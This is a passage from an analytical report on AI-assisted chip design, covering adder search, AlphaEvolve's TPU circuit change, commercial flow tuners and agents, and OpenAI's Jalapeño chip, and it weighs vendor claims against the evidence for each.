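Roy and colleagues' 32-bit adders were 2–8% smaller at most speeds, and up to 16.0% smaller, than textbook adders and those found by earlier search methods. Their 64-bit adders were 12–20% smaller over a wide range of speeds, and up to 30.2% smaller. The team then rebuilt seven of them in an 8-nanometre process with a commercial synthesis tool. These were smaller and faster than the tool's own adders, except at the highest speed. The 16.0% and 30.2% savings come from the first comparison.

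The team also trained a version on a simple formula that counts operations and estimates delay from how many others each one feeds. By that formula, its adders were up to 11.7% smaller than those from simulated annealing. After synthesis, however, some of the older adders were both smaller and faster. Like AlphaChip's proxy cost, the formula was an unreliable guide to the finished circuit. For adders, the search can train on synthesis results instead, because synthesis takes seconds, while finishing the layout of a large block can take days.

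The effect on a whole chip is modest. If adders take up 5% of a block's area, making them 10% smaller shrinks the block by 0.5%. Roy and colleagues didn't optimise power, and they assumed that all input bits arrive at the same time, which is often untrue inside a larger circuit.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

Google DeepMind applied its AlphaEvolve system to a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit that Google's engineers had already optimised heavily. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system rewrote the hardware description to remove unnecessary bits, and that Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

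If a designer reserved 12 bits for the sum of four products of 4-bit numbers, the top two bits would always be 0, because the sum is at most 4 × 15 × 15 = 900, which fits in 10 bits. Removing those two bits would save gates and wires without changing any result.

The new circuit has to give the same output as the old one for every possible input. Testing every input is impractical even for small circuits, because a 32-bit adder has 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. Engineers normally use formal equivalence checking instead. The software connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds gates that output 1 wherever the circuits' output bits differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates output 1. A proof that no such input exists shows that the circuits are equivalent, while any input the solver finds gives engineers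 a case where the new circuit fails. Multipliers are especially hard for these solvers, so engineers often split them into smaller parts and prove each part separately.

Google DeepMind says only that such a proposal must pass "robust verification methods", and Google's TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct. This strict check is a major reason language models suit the task, because a wrong proposal wastes some computing time but doesn't reach the chip.

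AlphaEvolve's change probably made almost no difference to the finished chip, because the synthesis software later removed the same bits. The change mainly showed that a language model could find a correct improvement in expert code and write it in a form that engineers can read and check. Even a saving that synthesis would have missed has a limited effect on the whole chip. If a circuit takes up 10% of a chip and shrinks by 2%, the chip shrinks by 0.2%.

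Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the AlphaEvolve system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says one of its circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. Google hasn't published how much area or power that circuit saves.

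## What have companies gained from automated design in production?

Companies report that automated design saves engineers a lot of time but improves the chips themselves less. OpenAI, for example, says AI made some of the arithmetic blocks on its first chip 8–10% smaller. Most published figures come from companies that sell the tools, and few include a baseline for comparison. In 2026 these companies began moving from programs that tune the settings of design software to language-model agents that operate the software. Faster design shortens only part of the time it takes to get a working chip, because manufacturing and increasing production take longer than design.

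### Tuning the design software

The two best-known commercial optimisers are DSO.ai, which the EDA supplier Synopsys launched in 2020, and Cerebrus, which Cadence launched in 2021. Both run the supplier's ordinary place-and-route software many times with different settings and learn which ones suit the design. These settings include how densely to pack the cells, how hard to work on timing, and how much space to leave around macros. Engineers used to adjust them by hand, from experience.

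Nobody can try all the combinations. Ten settings with five values each give about 9.8 million. If a run takes 12 hours and a company has 50 machines, trying them all would take 267 years. A tuner therefore works in rounds:

1. The engineers choose a goal, such as the lowest power at a given clock speed, and list the settings that the program may change.
2. The program starts a batch of runs with different settings.
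3. It checks timing and congestion after each stage, stops the runs that look poor, and gives their machines to better ones.
4. It uses the results to choose the next batch, and can reuse what it learned on the next version of the block.

Synopsys (2025) says its AI tools use reinforcement learning. AlphaChip does too, but it learns to place the macros directly. A flow tuner leaves their positions to the placement software and can learn from the power, performance and area that the software reports after routing. This avoids the proxy cost that misled AlphaChip. If the tuner includes the default settings in its trials, its best result can't be worse than theirs. But it can only find layouts that the underlying software can produce, and every trial uses computing time and software licences.

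Trying many settings helps even without learning. If the power of the finished layouts varies with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of 50 runs will on average use about 4.5% less power than a typical run. The saving is real because the company manufactures that layout. But comparing the best of 50 tuned runs with a single default run doesn't show how much the learning contributed. A fair test would give random search the same number of runs, as Krishnan and colleagues did for architecture search.

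### Tape-outs and gains before the agents

In February 2023 Synopsys announced that customers had taped out 100 commercial designs with DSO.ai. It cited productivity gains of more than 3x and power savings of up to 25%. One customer, the memory maker SK hynix, said DSO.ai had reduced the area of a design's cells by 15% and the die size by 5%. When Cadence launched Cerebrus, it claimed up to 10x the productivity and up to 20% better power, performance and area. Samsung's foundry said Cerebrus had cut power by more than 8% on some critical blocks in a few days, compared with many months of manual work.

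Samsung's figure is the most informative of these because it includes a comparison, though not a very precise one. The companies don't state what the tool was compared with for the other figures. A 15% smaller area means little without knowing how long engineers had worked on the earlier version. "Up to" figures describe the best case, so the typical gain is lower.

Customers pay for the tools and take the risk of manufacturing the result, so the tape-out count is good evidence that the tools work well enough for production. It doesn't show much about whether they produce better chips, just as the TPU tape-outs don't show that AlphaChip beat the alternatives.

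### Open tests of flow tuning

Academic researchers can test flow tuning on the open-source OpenROAD tools. The results depend heavily on the design, as Shi and colleagues found when they tuned Re2MaP through the full flow.

*ORFS-agent* (2025) replaces part of the statistical search with a language model. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser receives only numbers, so it can't use the name of a setting such as "core utilization" to infer that the setting is related to congestion. The agent reads the log files of earlier runs, looks up intermediate results and changes the settings, much as an engineer would. It can beat Bayesian optimisation with fewer runs of the design flow. It also works with any general-purpose language model, which avoids the cost of training, hosting and maintaining a specialised one, which can reach $10,000.

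However, the results depend heavily on the choice of model. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) tests ORFS-agent with two open models on a new benchmark, PostEDA-Bench. Each model read a description of the flow's settings and chose which ones to search and over what range. A Bayesian search with the same budget then looked for the best values, which amplified both good and bad interpretations of the settings. On tasks with several goals, such as lower power and a faster clock, the search raised the score of Qwen3.5-122B from 35.5 to 67.8, the best in the comparison. The score of the smaller Gemma-4-31B fell from 16.3 to −15.9 on these tasks and from 69.3 to 47.3 on tasks with one goal.

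Trade-offs were the hardest part of the benchmark. The best result was 20.0 on tasks with several goals, compared with 64.6 on tasks with one goal. Models were much better at repairing violations of the factory's rules, where the best result was 95.0 on basic cases and 54.7 on those that needed geometric reasoning. Production chips nearly always involve trade-offs, so success on one goal is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on a commercial design.

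Other agents rewrite the hardware description before layout begins. *ARES* (Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues, 2026) used agents to edit a multiply-accumulate unit, the circuit that does most of the arithmetic in an AI chip. The agents ran synthesis after each edit and used the measurements to choose the next. On average they closed 91% of the gap between a language model's first draft and a version that experts had optimised by hand. For example, if the draft scored 200 and the experts' version 100, with lower being better, the agents would reach 109. The team also counted the cost of every model call, which earlier papers had mostly left out, and found that an elaborate memory of past designs gave no reliable improvement over pasting the same notes together.

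### The agents of 2026

A tuner picks values from a fixed list. An agent can also read an error report, edit the design or a script, decide which tool to run next, and continue for hours. This makes agents useful for verification, which means checking that a design meets its specification.

Much of verification consists of running simulated tests until they cover nearly all the situations the engineers planned for, a goal called coverage closure. Engineers spend a lot of labour and computing on the last few percent of coverage, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys showcases NVIDIA collaboration*. Synopsys and Nvidia are developing an agent that breaks the goal into smaller tasks, works on them without supervision and traces the causes of failures.

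In September 2026 Synopsys introduced Autopilot, a platform that runs such agents for verification, layout, analog circuits and manufacturing. Customers can connect their own models and agents to it. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reports that the platform has seven specialised agents and that Synopsys plans to make it generally available by the end of 2026.

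The table lists the main claims about time and cost. They come from two press releases by Synopsys (2026), one from January about its customer AMD and one from July, and from two items on the trade site Design & Reuse, *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents* and *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*.

| Company | Date | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
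| AMD, with Synopsys tools | January 2026 | Productivity about 2x, design costs cut to a fifth, time to sign-off halved |
| Synopsys, with Microsoft | July 2026 | Up to 40% less time to find and fix faults |
| Siemens | August 2026 | Up to 10x shorter design time |
| Synopsys Autopilot | September 2026 | Up to 50x faster verification closure, 20% higher coverage, 30% higher productivity |

None of these headline figures has a baseline, such as the size of the design, the number of engineers or the tools they used before. All of them concern the design process, and none measures the speed or power use of the finished chip.

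The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Doubling productivity would halve AMD's labour costs, so a fivefold drop in overall design costs would also require other savings, perhaps on computing or late changes. The 50x and 30% figures for Autopilot are compatible if verification closure used to take a little under a quarter of the engineers' time, since doing it 50 times faster would make the whole job about 1.3 times as fast, but they may equally well come from different customers. The 30% is probably the better guide to what an engineering team would notice.

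Socionext, a Japanese custom chip designer, announced in October 2026 that it was using Cadence's InnoStack agent for the physical design of a large 3-nanometre chip. The company had previously used agents only for earlier stages such as verification. InnoStack takes over the repeated adjustment of placement, routing, timing and power wiring, while engineers keep the higher-level decisions. Hart (2026), in *3nm SoC Design Gains Agentic AI via Cadence and Socionext*, notes that Socionext has published no figures for the time saved, and that no EDA supplier has published independent data on how often agents finish a 3-nanometre layout.

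Start-ups promise more. Cognichip, which launched its system in September 2026, says it can write a specification, turn it into a hardware description, estimate PPA and verify the result. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports the company's claim that the system cuts design time from months to days. Cognichip trained its models on more than ten million examples, some of them synthetic because most real chip designs are secret. Its product chief says the system verifies its own work so that designers don't have to. This saves labour, but if the system misreads the specification, it may write a wrong circuit and tests that the circuit passes. Engineers normally reduce this risk by having different people write the design and the tests.

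Current agents connect a general-purpose model to the design tools. Under a September 2026 agreement, OpenAI will instead license Synopsys's software to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model specialised in running these tools and interpreting their output. Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* mentions early trials with chip companies but no results.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

The most detailed public case is Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI designed with Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest cycle for an advanced high-performance chip of this kind. It credits its own engineers, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and AI models that sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI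 unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* pointed out that it was unclear at the time how much the models had helped.

The nine-month figure also depends on when the count starts. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from mid-2024, when the first team members were hired, to the tape-out in November 2025. According to Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI cut typical development times in half. That would make the typical time 18 months by OpenAI's count and 32 months by the longer one. Either way, the comparison is with other companies' projects, and OpenAI also had plenty of money and an experienced partner. Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as a sign that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention the money and the strength of the team.

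There is better evidence for AI's effect on the circuits. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had reduced the area of the vector units by 8% and that of the matrix engine by 10%, and had improved the timing and power of both. These gains are measured against the team's initial blocks, so they may include improvements that engineers would have made anyway. OpenAI also didn't specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions for these figures. If the matrix engine took up 30% of the die and the vector units 10%, the reductions would free up about 3.8% of the die.

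In November 2026, OpenAI published more about these circuits and reported that its models had also improved designs for AMD and for open processor cores based on the RISC-V standard.

On a public benchmark, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, though OpenAI supplied the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, because it and Jalapeño both use the latest type of memory. Against Rubin's published results, Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt and about the same output per dollar.

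Judging by the area savings, little of the performance can be due to AI-designed circuits. OpenAI attributes it to an architecture that moves data less and keeps the arithmetic units busy. Shan and colleagues credit the joint design of hardware and software. AI may have helped indirectly by letting the engineers try more alternatives, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure that effect.

### Will AI speed up its own hardware?

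OpenAI argues that this work creates a cycle in which better models help to design better chips, which make computing cheaper, which in turn allows better models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, makes a broader argument in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, adding products and customer demand to the cycle.

Jalapeño's schedule shows how much of the cycle lies outside design. The dates below follow from the accounts by OpenAI and Shan and colleagues.

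| Step | Date | Months since design began |
|---|---|---|
| Design begins | about February 2025 | 0 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 9 |
| First chips in the laboratory | about May 2026 | 15 |
| First deployment (plan) | end of 2026 | 22 |
| Most of the production (plan) | late 2027 | about 33 |

If AI halved the design time from 18 months to nine, it shortened the path to volume production from 42 months to 33, about a fifth. Even if design took no time, the rest would still take 24 months. Some of that time goes to software, testing and sourcing parts, which AI may also speed up, but the wafers still have to pass through hundreds of steps in the factory.

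A design mistake can mean manufacturing a chip again. By August 2026 OpenAI had a revised version of its Jalapeño chip in production, with about 25% better performance per watt than the first. The engineers needed silicon from the first version to learn some of what to change. If agents write designs faster than anyone can check them, verification becomes the bottleneck, and a missed fault delays the chip by months.

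New manufacturing processes take longer still. TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a generation such as A14, building the factories and raising output to high volume now takes five to seven years, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). TSMC has already settled its roadmap to 2029. At that pace, a new process developed with the help of 2026 AI tools from the start would reach high volume between 2031 and 2033.

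These delays slow the feedback loop but don't stop it. A company can design a better chip for an existing process, and most of the past gains in AI chips came from architecture. Companies can also overlap their projects. OpenAI says its second generation is deep in development and its third is taking shape, so new chips could appear every year even if each takes nearly three years. But engineers must then settle much of the next design before they have learned how the last one performs in use.

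Making chip design cheaper might improve performance more than making it faster, because it would make specialised chips worthwhile for smaller markets. By the estimates in Google's FAST study, halving the cost of a design would halve the number of chips a company has to install to recover that cost, from a few thousand to between 1,082 and 1,767. The benefit is limited, though, because specialising a chip for a single network added little in that study.

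AI models can help design the chips that later models run on, but so far there is little evidence that this cycle accelerates. The models that helped design Jalapeño ran on Nvidia's chips, and Jalapeño is not yet in regular service, so OpenAI has not completed the cycle once. Google has completed it more often, having used AlphaChip layouts in its TPUs since 2020, but it hasn't published how much these layouts contributed to later models.

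Engineers can design and test software much faster than hardware because it doesn't have to be manufactured. OpenAI reports that for selected parts of one language model, AI-written programs for Jalapeño ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. OpenAI's engineers can also test programs before a chip exists, using a simulator that predicts performance to within 5% of measured values. For Jalapeño, then, the clearest gains from AI came after the hardware was finished.
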